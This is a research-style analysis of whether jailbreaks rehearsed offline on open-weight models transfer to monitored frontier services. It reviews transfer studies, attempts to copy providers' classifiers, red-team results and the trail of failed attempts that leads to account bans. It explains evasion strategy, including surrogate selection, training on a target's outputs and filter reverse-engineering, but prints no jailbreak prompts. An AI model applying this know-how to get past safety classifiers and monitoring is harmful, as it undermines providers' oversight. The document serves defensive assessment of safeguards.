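The market was still operating in May 2025, when US, Dutch and Finnish authorities took down AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes as one of the largest services of its type. AVCheck let customers scan files and web addresses "without alerting antivirus vendors", according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*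 reported that the authorities seized its domain and three others on 27 May. The seized sites also offered "crypting", which makes malware harder for antivirus programs to recognise, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*.

ITPro's *AVCheck cyber crime service snared in police takedown* reports that investigators made undercover purchases and traced email addresses to known ransomware groups, and that Dutch police put up a fake login page to deter users. TechNadu's *Operation Endgame* reports that the police also obtained a database of usernames, email addresses and payment details.

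The precedent supports the claim that attackers rehearse when rehearsal is cheap and useful, at least in ordinary cybercrime. It also shows that defenders can lose sight of a large amount of testing. However, it is a poor guide to how easy it would be to catch people who rehearse jailbreaks. Scan4You and AVCheck had operators to arrest, servers to seize and customers who left payment details, whereas someone who runs an open-weight model at home needs no such service after downloading it.

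The malware developers had the easier task in two other respects. AVCheck's customers could test against real antivirus products, so a clean result was good evidence of what would happen on a victim's computer. Success on an open-weight model is much weaker evidence about a frontier service whose classifiers run on the provider's servers. Trend Micro's experience suggests why that matters, since it could still see only the checks that ran on its own servers. Malware developers could also finish testing and then attack computers that the antivirus company didn't control, whereas someone who wants a frontier model's help has to send every question to the provider.

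## How often jailbreaks carry over from open models to frontier models

Offline rehearsal helps an attacker only if jailbreaks developed on open-weight models also work on the monitored service. Published success rates for transferred attacks on proprietary models range from about 2 to about 90 per cent. Much of this spread comes from differences in the attack, the number of attempts and the definition of success. Most of the tests were designed to measure the models themselves, but a result from a hosted model also reflects any classifier the provider runs alongside it.

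### The early disagreement

The attack that Zou, Wang and colleagues published in 2023 suggested that jailbreaks might normally transfer from open models to frontier models. Their prompts, developed on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45 per cent on GPT-4 and Claude 1, according to the summary in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026).

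However, Angell and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 for the view that transfer is unreliable, especially when the target has had heavy safety training. One is *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, by Meade, Patel and Reddy. In the other, Schaeffer and colleagues reported failing to find image jailbreaks that transfer between vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text.

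The 2023 method also transfers poorly to newer models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of its transfer from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It succeeded 2.0 and 2.7 per cent of the time, respectively, while the paper's own attack succeeded 64.0 and 71.3 per cent of the time. The comparison probably favours the new attack, since its inventors ran the test and replayed only prompts that had already worked on Qwen3-8B. Still, the large gap suggests that the newer models resist a famous attack much better than they resist transferred attacks in general.

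### What predicts transfer

Angell and colleagues studied when jailbreaks transfer between models, using 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model, or about two million answers. A separate model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

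From the ten scores *s*_1 to *s*_10 they calculated two quantities for each input:

strength = (*s*_1 + *s*_2 + … + *s*_10) / 10

success = the largest of *s*_1, …, *s*_10

If an input gets nine refusals and one answer that scores 0.9, its strength is 0.09 and its success is 0.9. Strength measures how reliably the jailbreak works, and success measures the worst outcome in ten attempts.

They also measured how similarly two models represent language. On the way to an answer, a model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers found the 100 other prompts whose lists were closest to it. They did this separately in each model and then compared the results:

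similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in at least one)

A score of 1 means the models agree completely about which prompts are alike. The researchers used harmless prompts so that the score wouldn't depend on the safety training that makes a model refuse.

A jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model, generally more accurately when the two models were similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. That might mean it also holds for frontier models, but the study included none.

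Angell and colleagues scored each pair of models by the probability that an input that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than one that failed. This is not a transfer rate, and it can be high even if very few inputs succeed on the target. The result suggests that attackers can often tell which of their jailbreaks are most likely to carry over, which would spare them some failed attempts on the service. It doesn't show whether any of those jailbreaks would succeed there. Outsiders also can't calculate the similarity score for a closed model, because they would need its internal representations.

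Attackers may be able to increase similarity without measuring it. When Angell and colleagues trained a source model on a target's answers to harmless questions, the two models became more alike. In the pair with the largest gain, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours to about 59. Transfer improved in all three pairs, both for known jailbreaks and for new attacks developed on the retrained source. Because the researchers changed the similarity themselves, this is better evidence of a causal link than the comparison across 20 models.

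The experiment also weakens Debenedetti and colleagues' argument that training a surrogate on a target's answers triggers flags, since harmless examples were enough to improve transfer. But the largest target had only 27 billion parameters, and similarity hardly changed when the researchers tried the same training within one model family. An attacker who imitates a frontier model could gain much less.

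### Why some attacks stay with one model

Models trained on similar text tend to represent it in similar ways. Angell and colleagues think that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in this representation, and that it transfers when a second model represents the prompt in nearly the same way and so has nearly the same flaw. The final version of their paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that jailbreaks built around a persona transfer far more often than those that use a cipher. This fits the explanation, because all the models have learned ordinary language from large amounts of text, but each may handle a cipher in its own way.

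Gupta and colleagues proved for a simple case that changes to the input carry over between models, while changes to a network's internal state usually don't. They also tested this on real models by directly altering the internal representations of image classifiers and language models. These attacks worked on the models they were aimed at but failed to transfer. Such attacks did transfer between vision-language models whose internal geometries matched closely enough. Angell and colleagues also found that alignment between representations matters.

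The later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, uses the same idea to explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer. Text enters a model through a tokenizer, which splits it into pieces from a fixed set that different models can share. Images pass through a component that each model learns for itself, so altering an image acts much like changing one model's internal state. If this explanation is right, the 2024 failures to transfer image jailbreaks are weak evidence about whether text jailbreaks transfer.

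The distinction also limits what an attacker gains from controlling an open model's weights. The owner of a private copy can always disable its safeguards by modifying it, but that doesn't by itself produce a prompt to send to a monitored service. The attacker still needs one that works on an unmodified model.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes failed transfer partly to overfitting, where an automated search produces prompts that depend on details of the model it ran on. This may partly explain why the 2023 method did so poorly on o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

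Transfer can be rare even within one developer's line of models. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes attacks replayed between four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The attacks produced harmful answers 12.3 to 33.7 per cent of the time on the generation they were developed against, but only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent on the others. Attacks from the other generations succeeded least often on Gemma 4, at 1.4 to 2.8 per cent. This may be because the generations represent language differently, or because Google trained Gemma 4 to refuse better.

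These rates would be much higher under a looser scoring rule. Gemma 3 failed to refuse 44 to 46 per cent of the transferred attacks but gave a harmful answer to only 4.5 to 6.7 per cent. The first version of the paper reported the higher figures as its transfer rates. In Angell and colleagues' experiments, weaker judges also often counted harmless answers as successful jailbreaks.

### Results on frontier models

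An attacker who rehearses needs jailbreaks to carry over from an open model to a stronger, closed one, which may be harder than the reverse. *SoK* (2026), a survey that ran its own tests, took jailbreaks from models including Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 and tried them on three open models with at most 27 billion parameters. The best attack succeeded about 43 per cent of the time on average, and several attacks worked better on these targets than on their source models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that the largest open model in its tests was much less vulnerable to jailbreaks from smaller or different models.

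Some evidence suggests that jailbreaks can carry over from smaller models to larger ones. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, used private models to learn which of 70 published jailbreaks to try on a target. Choices learned on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had an 87 per cent success rate on the 27-billion-parameter version, compared with 89 per cent for choices learned on the larger model itself. But this is an easy case, because the two models belong to the same generation of the same family.

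Two recent papers measured transfer to much stronger models. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks developed on Qwen2.5-14B had success rates of 17.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9 per cent on GPT-5.1 and 47.5 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. The attack in *CoFiBreak* (2026), developed on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.6 for 13.2 per cent of requests with one attempt and 52.8 per cent with ten. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 45.3 and 89.9 per cent.

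These rates are high enough to make rehearsal useful. In the earlier model, where the tenth failure closes the account, an attacker with a 13.2 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail 6.6 times on average before the first success, and would be banned before any success about 24 per cent of the time. The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of target, since the 2023 method's success rate of 2.0 to 2.7 per cent would raise the chance of a ban to between 76 and 82 per cent.

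An attacker who needs many answers is in a worse position. Suppose someone sent 100 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.6, tried each up to ten times, and had the success rate reported in *CoFiBreak*. About 53 requests would yield an answer. The other 47 would produce about 470 failed attempts, almost nine for every answer obtained, not counting failures on requests that eventually worked. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts should have yielded answers to about 76 per cent of requests instead of 52.8, so some requests must be much harder than others. Rehearsal would hide the development of these attacks, but using them would still leave a long record of failures. To avoid this, an attacker would need a jailbreak that is universal on the target as well as on the surrogate.

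Shukla and colleagues also tried their method on one proprietary model, xAI's Grok. Choices learned on Llama-3.1-8B gave a success rate of 21 per cent. They call the test preliminary, and the rate varied considerably with the model's settings and even with the time of day. The paper's main text gives neither the number of requests nor a figure for Grok without jailbreaks, so it is unclear how much of the 21 per cent came from the jailbreaks. The open models in the study answered about 44 per cent of the harmful test requests without a jailbreak. The Grok result therefore supports only the claim that some transfer to proprietary models may be possible.

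The least favourable results for attackers come from the related problem of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) report in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that their best attack succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time on Qwen3-4B. Attacks developed on that model succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

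When Hofer and colleagues developed attacks on GPT-5 directly, about 5 per cent succeeded, and in about 30 per cent of tasks at least one of four attempts succeeded. They concluded that needing access to the target is still a meaningful barrier. The study tested prompt injection, which differs from jailbreaking, and the test was strict because software checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's action. A model with four billion parameters is also a very weak stand-in for GPT-5. But the result is a reason not to generalise from the successes in papers whose main purpose is to present a new attack.

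### One template on 23 models

Researchers can also test how much models have in common by giving them all the same jailbreak. In September 2026 an independent researcher published results for one fixed template on 23 models from seven providers. A user can insert any harmful request into the template. The test used 179 requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A model judge rated how specific and convincing each answer was, and only a perfect score counted as a success.

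With reasoning switched off, the template succeeded on 99.4 per cent of requests to the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2.5. It succeeded on 34.1 per cent of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It never succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 5, although an older Anthropic model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had given a fully harmful answer to every request. None of the 23 models tested was from OpenAI.

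The researcher developed the template in a few hours on a single model that was not open, and it then worked unchanged on most of the frontier models available at the time. The evaluation therefore measures how many models share a weakness. It does not measure how well success on a private model predicts success on a monitored one, which is what rehearsal depends on.

This evaluation shows how an easy surrogate could mislead an attacker. An attacker who had tried the template only on those three open models would have had almost perfect results, and could not have known that it would work about a third of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and never on Claude Opus 4.6. Both this evaluation and the results from Angell and colleagues suggest that the choice of surrogate matters a great deal.

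The zeros for Anthropic's models may overstate how well they would resist a jailbreak rehearsed offline. The researcher began reporting the template to developers in September 2025, and some of them fixed the weakness, so newer models may resist it better than an equally good template that nobody has reported. A jailbreak rehearsed offline would be unreported when first used. Classifiers outside the models also seem to have contributed to the zeros, since about half of the requests to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 returned no text. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned no empty responses and still scored zero, so its training may have been enough.

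The rates for Moonshot AI's two Kimi models fell sharply when the models reasoned, meaning that they worked through the problem in writing before answering. Kimi K2.5's rate fell from 99.4 to 23.5 per cent when the researcher set reasoning to high, and Kimi K3's fell from 20.1 per cent to zero. Kimi K3 identified the prompt as a jailbreak in at least 86 per cent of its reasoning records. Reasoning doesn't always help, since the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 91.6 to 98.9 per cent.

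Anyone who tested Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off would overestimate the template's success with reasoning on by a factor of about four. A difference in settings could easily hide or exaggerate transfer between two models, so a transfer rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers report the settings of both.

The table brings together the main tests. AdvBench and HarmBench are standard sets of harmful requests.

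| Test | Source | Target | Attempts allowed | Requests or scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 20 open models | The same 20 models | 10 answers per input | Model judge scores harm and helpfulness | Strength on the source predicts success, especially between similar models |
| *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* | One Gemma generation | Other Gemma generations | Replay of finished attacks | Answer must be harmful | 1.4–7.9% |
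| *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini; Gemini 2.5 Flash | Replay of prompts that worked on the source | AdvBench | 2023 method: 2.0%; 2.7%. New attack: 64.0%; 71.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Opus 4.5; GPT-5.1; Gemini 3 Pro | Unclear | Model judge | 17.5%; 32.9%; 47.5% |
| *CoFiBreak* | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 4.6; GPT-5-mini; Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1, then 10 | HarmBench | 1 attempt: 13.2%; 10.7%; 45.3%. 10 attempts: 52.8%; 35.2%; 89.9% |
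| Shukla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Grok | 1 by default | Model judge: harmful or not | 21% |
| Hofer and colleagues (prompt injection) | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5; Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rate per attempt | Agent carries out the attacker's action | Under 2%; up to 7.7% |
| 23-model evaluation, reasoning off | Not developed on open models | Three open models; Gemini 3.1 Pro; three recent Claude models | 1 | Perfect score from a model judge | 99.4%; 34.1%; 0% |

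In the tests with an open-weight source and a frontier target, Gemini models were consistently easier to jailbreak than Claude models, a difference that a single transfer rate for "frontier models" would hide. The standard request sets may also be a poor guide to the most dangerous uses. Shukla and colleagues note that these sets favour a wide range of categories over technical depth. The UK AI Security Institute's testers needed hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only minutes to break its other safeguards.

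### Newer Claude models

The latest Anthropic model in the transfer tests above is Claude Opus 4.6. For later models, the closest evidence comes from attacks developed on the target itself. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that, in an automated campaign, the most effective type of attack succeeded on 8.8 per cent of harmful requests to Claude Fable 5.1, 8.5 per cent to Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0 per cent to Claude Fable 5. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it.

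These rates are below the 13.2 per cent that *CoFiBreak* reports for a single transferred attempt on Claude Opus 4.6, even though the attackers in the newer study could adapt to refusals. The models may have improved, but stricter scoring and weaker attacks could also explain the difference. Newer models are not always more robust. On the tests given to all three models, attacks succeeded 2.72 per cent of the time on Claude Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent on its successor, Claude Fable 5.1.

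The successful attacks usually worked within one or two revisions, so private rehearsal would spare an attacker only a couple of visible failures on those requests. It could help the attacker avoid many more on the roughly nine in ten requests that the campaign never broke, but only if the attacker could use an open model to find a jailbreak that this kind of direct search had missed.

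## Whether attackers can copy the defences around a frontier model

The transfer tests described so far mostly measured whether a jailbreak developed on one model gets a harmful answer from another. On a well-defended service, the prompt and the answer also have to get past the provider's classifiers, and the account has to pass any later review. An attacker who wants to rehearse all of this needs a surrogate for the whole system, most of which is private.

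### What the surrogate has to resemble

The model's own refusals are usually the easiest layer to defeat. When Davies and colleagues attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, they got past the models' refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had already found by hand. They note that human attackers routinely get past refusals but struggle against dedicated classifiers. The rate at which jailbreaks transfer between two models may therefore be high yet a poor guide to success on requests that the classifiers cover.

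A more capable open-weight model isn't necessarily a better surrogate. In a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the company Grey Swan AI, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Davies attributed most of the recent progress to deliberate investment in safeguards. According to the summary of his talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

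The classifiers are harder to imitate. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. An outsider can follow the published method but doesn't have the same examples or know the score at which the provider blocks a request. Even with an exact copy of the classifier, the outsider might not know whether a prompt would get through, because a prompt that scores 0.4 will pass a filter set to block at 0.5 but not one set to block at 0.3.

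Anthropic's newer design also depends on the inside of the model. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe, which is a very cheap classifier that reads Claude's internal activations, screens all traffic. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Sharma and colleagues give the final score for those exchanges as

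*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier

where *z*_probe and *z*_classifier are the raw scores from the two parts. An attacker could build a similar probe on an open-weight model, but it would read a different model's activations, and outsiders can't measure how different they are. The two parts also tend to make different mistakes, so a prompt that fools a copy of one may not fool the other.

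Account review is the hardest layer to rehearse, because a private copy has no provider to ban its user. An attacker could simulate bans, but would have to guess what the provider flags and how many flags lead to a ban. If the provider reviews accounts silently, the attacker gets no feedback even from the real service until the ban. Tests of attacks on classifiers often leave this layer out. Davies and colleagues, for example, used accounts exempt from bans.

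### Whether one filter can stand in for another

Little of the evidence on whether attacks transfer between classifiers concerns the kind that frontier developers use. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports that images altered to fool one image-safety classifier succeeded against it 75.6 to 85.9 per cent of the time, but against other such classifiers only 0.7 to 3.7 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because the attack made classifiers block harmless images and because image attacks seem to transfer less well than text attacks.

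A test with text had less extreme results. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), frontier models rated the risk of 49 harmful prompts that had fooled a small local classifier. Depending on the model, the ratings caught between 49 and 96 per cent of the prompts. These were general-purpose models following a one-line instruction, so a classifier trained for the job might do better.

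An attacker might also train a copy of the filter on the real filter's decisions. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports doing this for the filters of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. When trained on jailbreaks and tested on prompt injections, the copy of ChatGPT's filter correctly ranked a random pair of prompts, one from each of the two classes the filter separates, about 96 per cent of the time. When trained on prompt injections and tested on jailbreaks, it did so 88 per cent of the time.

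Attackers may therefore be able to learn hidden rules, but they would have to query the service, which raises flags again, as Debenedetti and colleagues noted of image filters. General filters may also be easier to copy than a specialised classifier for biology. A copy that predicts the original's decisions on ordinary prompts well could still be wrong about the unusual prompts that fool the original.

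### A transferred attack on a full set of safeguards

McKenzie and colleagues came closest to testing offline rehearsal directly. They built a surrogate and a target by putting different safeguards around the same open-weight model, Qwen3-14B. Each had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The surrogate's classifiers were Qwen3 models with a simple instruction, while the target's were Gemma 2 models with a more complex instruction that included examples.

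The researchers used the surrogate to develop the part of the attack that defeats the classifiers, then tried it on the target. The attack obtained harmful answers to 33 per cent of the requests in ClearHarm, a set of especially harmful requests with no obvious innocent use. When they developed the attack on the target itself, the figure was 71 per cent. An existing jailbreak with nothing added to defeat the classifiers never succeeded.

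Rehearsal also greatly reduced the amount of searching a provider could see. The direct attack took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor, while the transferred attack took 15. Judging by its settings, the direct search made roughly 800,000 queries to the target, about as many as Davies and colleagues needed against OpenAI's classifier.

However, the 33 per cent measures how often only the part of a jailbreak aimed at the classifiers transferred, because both sets of safeguards protected the same model. To save time, the researchers also chose which versions to carry over by checking them against the target's individual classifiers. Someone attacking a real service would have to make those checks on the service itself, and might not be able to test its classifiers separately.

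The attack also made up to 40 attempts at each request, which McKenzie and colleagues present as a small number of queries. It is small compared with the direct search, but an attacker who tried 100 requests and failed on 67 would make 2,680 failed attempts on those 67 alone, or about 81 for every request that worked. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 1 per cent. In the earlier model, where each failure raises a flag and the tenth closes the account, 90 per cent of attackers with that chance would be banned before their first success. The real figure could be much lower, because a refusal by the model may not raise a flag.

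The researchers also say their transferred attack would not work against classifiers that read an answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's do. They found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking the components separately, but this did not test transfer from a surrogate.

Some features of the experiment favoured the defence. The target's classifiers refused 15 per cent of harmless requests, far too many for a commercial service, and only answers with the maximum harmfulness score counted as successes. Attackers with more time might also build a closer surrogate. The result shows that an attack can transfer between two sets of classifiers, but it is a poor guide to how often one would transfer to Claude or GPT.

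### No known surrogate attack on the leading classifiers

In February 2026, Davies and colleagues compared their method with other automated attacks, including those developed on a surrogate model. They knew of no other automated attack that had found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers or GPT-5's input classifier on the biological requests those systems are meant to block. No later example is known.

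This is meaningful evidence, because the UK AI Security Institute works with Anthropic and OpenAI and would probably have heard of a published success. Both companies also confirmed narrower claims about how new the institute's attack was. But most of the earlier methods had never been tried against classifiers, which partly explains why none had succeeded. The statement also covers only automated attacks, and people have found universal jailbreaks for these systems by hand. An attacker who had succeeded in private would have had no reason to publish.

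In the same paper, Davies and colleagues tried their method on a simple classifier, made by prompting GPT-4.1-nano. It succeeded in about 25,000 to 30,000 queries, less than a twentieth of what Anthropic's classifiers required. An attacker who practised only on the simple classifier would badly underestimate how hard Anthropic's are to beat. The researchers did find that an attack developed on a single question worked on many new ones, but this doesn't show that attacks transfer between classifiers.

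### How well the real classifiers resist people

Anthropic has paid outside testers to attack successive versions of its classifiers, and the results give a rough measure of how strong a rehearsed jailbreak would have to be. In the 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues report results for four designs. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The last column of the table counts attacks that answered all eight questions in that much detail.

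| Design | Model protected | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both sides | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

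Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The design refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for the system in the 2025 paper, so its greater strength doesn't seem to come from refusing more.

The numbers are too small to show precisely how much stronger the last design is than the first. If the two were equally weak, 198,000 queries should have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in the last design, but testers would still find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. That calculation makes the generous assumption that every query is independent, when testers often send many versions of one idea.

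Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. A zero in the last column therefore doesn't mean that nobody could break the system. A skilled attacker with a good surrogate might be closer to those experts than to the average participant.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four providers

Most services have not had to withstand this much public testing, and some are far weaker. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared models from four providers for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. They combined 67 components, most adapted from public sources, into 1,500 jailbreaks and tried the same set on every model. They chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester composed the other 500.

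The test used 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and continued only with the promising ones.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
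|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among the expert's 500 combinations, and none for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the combinations were universal in at least one domain, as were 46 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the expert had not tailored them to any particular model. An attacker with similar skills would have little need to rehearse against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and success on them would be a poor guide to success on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

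The costs in the table are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so ten minor variations of one jailbreak count as ten. A second measure estimates what one attacker would spend to find and confirm a first jailbreak, after allowing for near-duplicates. It gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the domains where random search succeeded. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), quotes $24 for cyber threats on Grok 4.5, apparently using the first measure, whereas the second gives $206.

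The announcement also describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 that obtained harmful information in every domain. If this means a universal jailbreak in every domain, the paper doesn't support it, because neither search found one for biology on Grok 4.5. Random search also found none for biology on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What a search that finds nothing can show

If a share *p* of all possible random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, the chance of finding none in 1,000 draws would be (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent, so the search makes a share much above that unlikely. But there are more than 100 million possible combinations, so even 300,000 working ones would be consistent with finding none.

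The $14,000 estimate rests on similar reasoning, and would have been higher if the researchers had tested more combinations and still found nothing. It is a lower bound only for attackers who use this toolkit as the researchers did. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses. They considered such attacks substantially more expensive to run, but noted that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The adaptive attack by Davies and colleagues broke an earlier Anthropic system with about $330 of queries, although the method took months to develop.

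Finding no universal jailbreak among the expert's 500 combinations is more relevant to prepared attacks. By the same calculation, this result would put the chance that a similar combination is universal on Claude Fable 5 below about 0.6 per cent. In the earlier model of bans, at least 94 per cent of attackers who relied on such combinations would lose their accounts before succeeding. But these combinations all came from one person and one set of components, and an attacker who had rehearsed against a good surrogate might use a quite different attack.

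The scoring probably missed some jailbreaks too. When people checked a sample of 600 answers, they found that the automated scorers had missed 24 per cent of the real successes overall and 33 per cent of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would have scored about 67 per cent and failed to count as universal. The misses can't have been spread quite evenly, because the same scorers found ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, but the zeros for biology on the weaker models may still be too low.

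This problem is less serious for the strongest models. The check included 100 answers from each of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and after a second review the human raters found no real successes among them.

### How a surrogate goes out of date

A surrogate may soon stop resembling the service it imitates. Anthropic's four designs differ in which parts of a conversation they read, how many stages they have and which models they are built on. Sharma and colleagues replaced the first design after testers found attacks that worked because neither classifier read the whole exchange. Someone who rehearsed against a copy of that design would probably learn to exploit the weakness that later designs were built to remove.

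Even a published test may describe a system that the provider has since changed. Sharma and colleagues write that their first robust prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so they modified it before wider use. Davies and colleagues attacked the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 as of 27 November 2025. Four days later, Anthropic began a month-long trial of the probe-based design on the same model's traffic, so the attack probably succeeded against an earlier version of the classifiers. Both companies already had countermeasures when the UK AI Security Institute published the attack.

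Exact prompts seem to go out of date faster than the techniques behind them. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have blocked the widely shared versions. The techniques still worked on two of the four providers' models. An attacker whose prepared prompt has stopped working may therefore be able to revise it without starting again.

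Updates don't always make a service harder to attack. Among the expert's combinations, the number of universal biological jailbreaks fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to zero on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the newer model had at least as many as the older one. Claude Fable 5's clean result may not hold for Claude Fable 5.1, because attacks in a separate study succeeded about three times as often on the newer model.

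The attacker usually can't tell from a private machine whether a surrogate is out of date. To find out, they have to try the jailbreak on the service, where the provider may flag a failed attempt. The problem is worse for someone who needs help over weeks or months, because the provider could change its safeguards several times before the last query.

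## Which traces remain after rehearsal

Rehearsal shortens the trail an attacker leaves on a monitored service but doesn't erase it. Some prepared jailbreaks will fail on the service, and an attacker whose jailbreak works still has to send every harmful request to the provider. The length of the remaining trail depends on how often an attempt on the service succeeds and how many answers the attacker needs. Whether anyone notices the trail depends mostly on how suspicious each query looks.

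### Failures left over from the search

The number of remaining failures depends on *s*, the chance that a single attempt on the service works, and a realistic value for *s* is hard to find. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 33 per cent success rate that McKenzie and colleagues achieved with up to 40 attempts per request would put *s* at about 1 per cent. The attacker would then fail (1 − *s*)/*s*, or about 99, times on average before the first success.

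But attempts are not equal. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed records of repeated jailbreak attempts with 159 harmful requests on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. For any single request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially as attempts accumulated, as it should if the attempts are independent. The average over all requests improved much more slowly on most models. After *k* attempts at each request, it roughly followed

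−log(average success rate) ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants that differ between models. Once most requests have yielded an answer, the left side is close to the share that still haven't. If *b* were 0.5, an attacker would have to make four times as many attempts to halve that share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this pattern appears only when enough requests have a single-attempt chance close to zero. A small Llama model was the exception, because the attack eventually worked on every request and no such group of very hard requests existed.

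The same published figure of 33 per cent can therefore describe very different situations. The table compares equal chances with an invented extreme case.

| | Every request equally hard | A third easy, the rest impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt works | 1% on every request | 50% on 33 requests in 100, zero on the others |
| Requests answered within 40 attempts | 33% | 33% |
| Average failures before a first success, choosing a request at random each time | 99 | 5 |
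| Average failures before answering one particular request | 99 | 1 if it is easy; no success if it is not |

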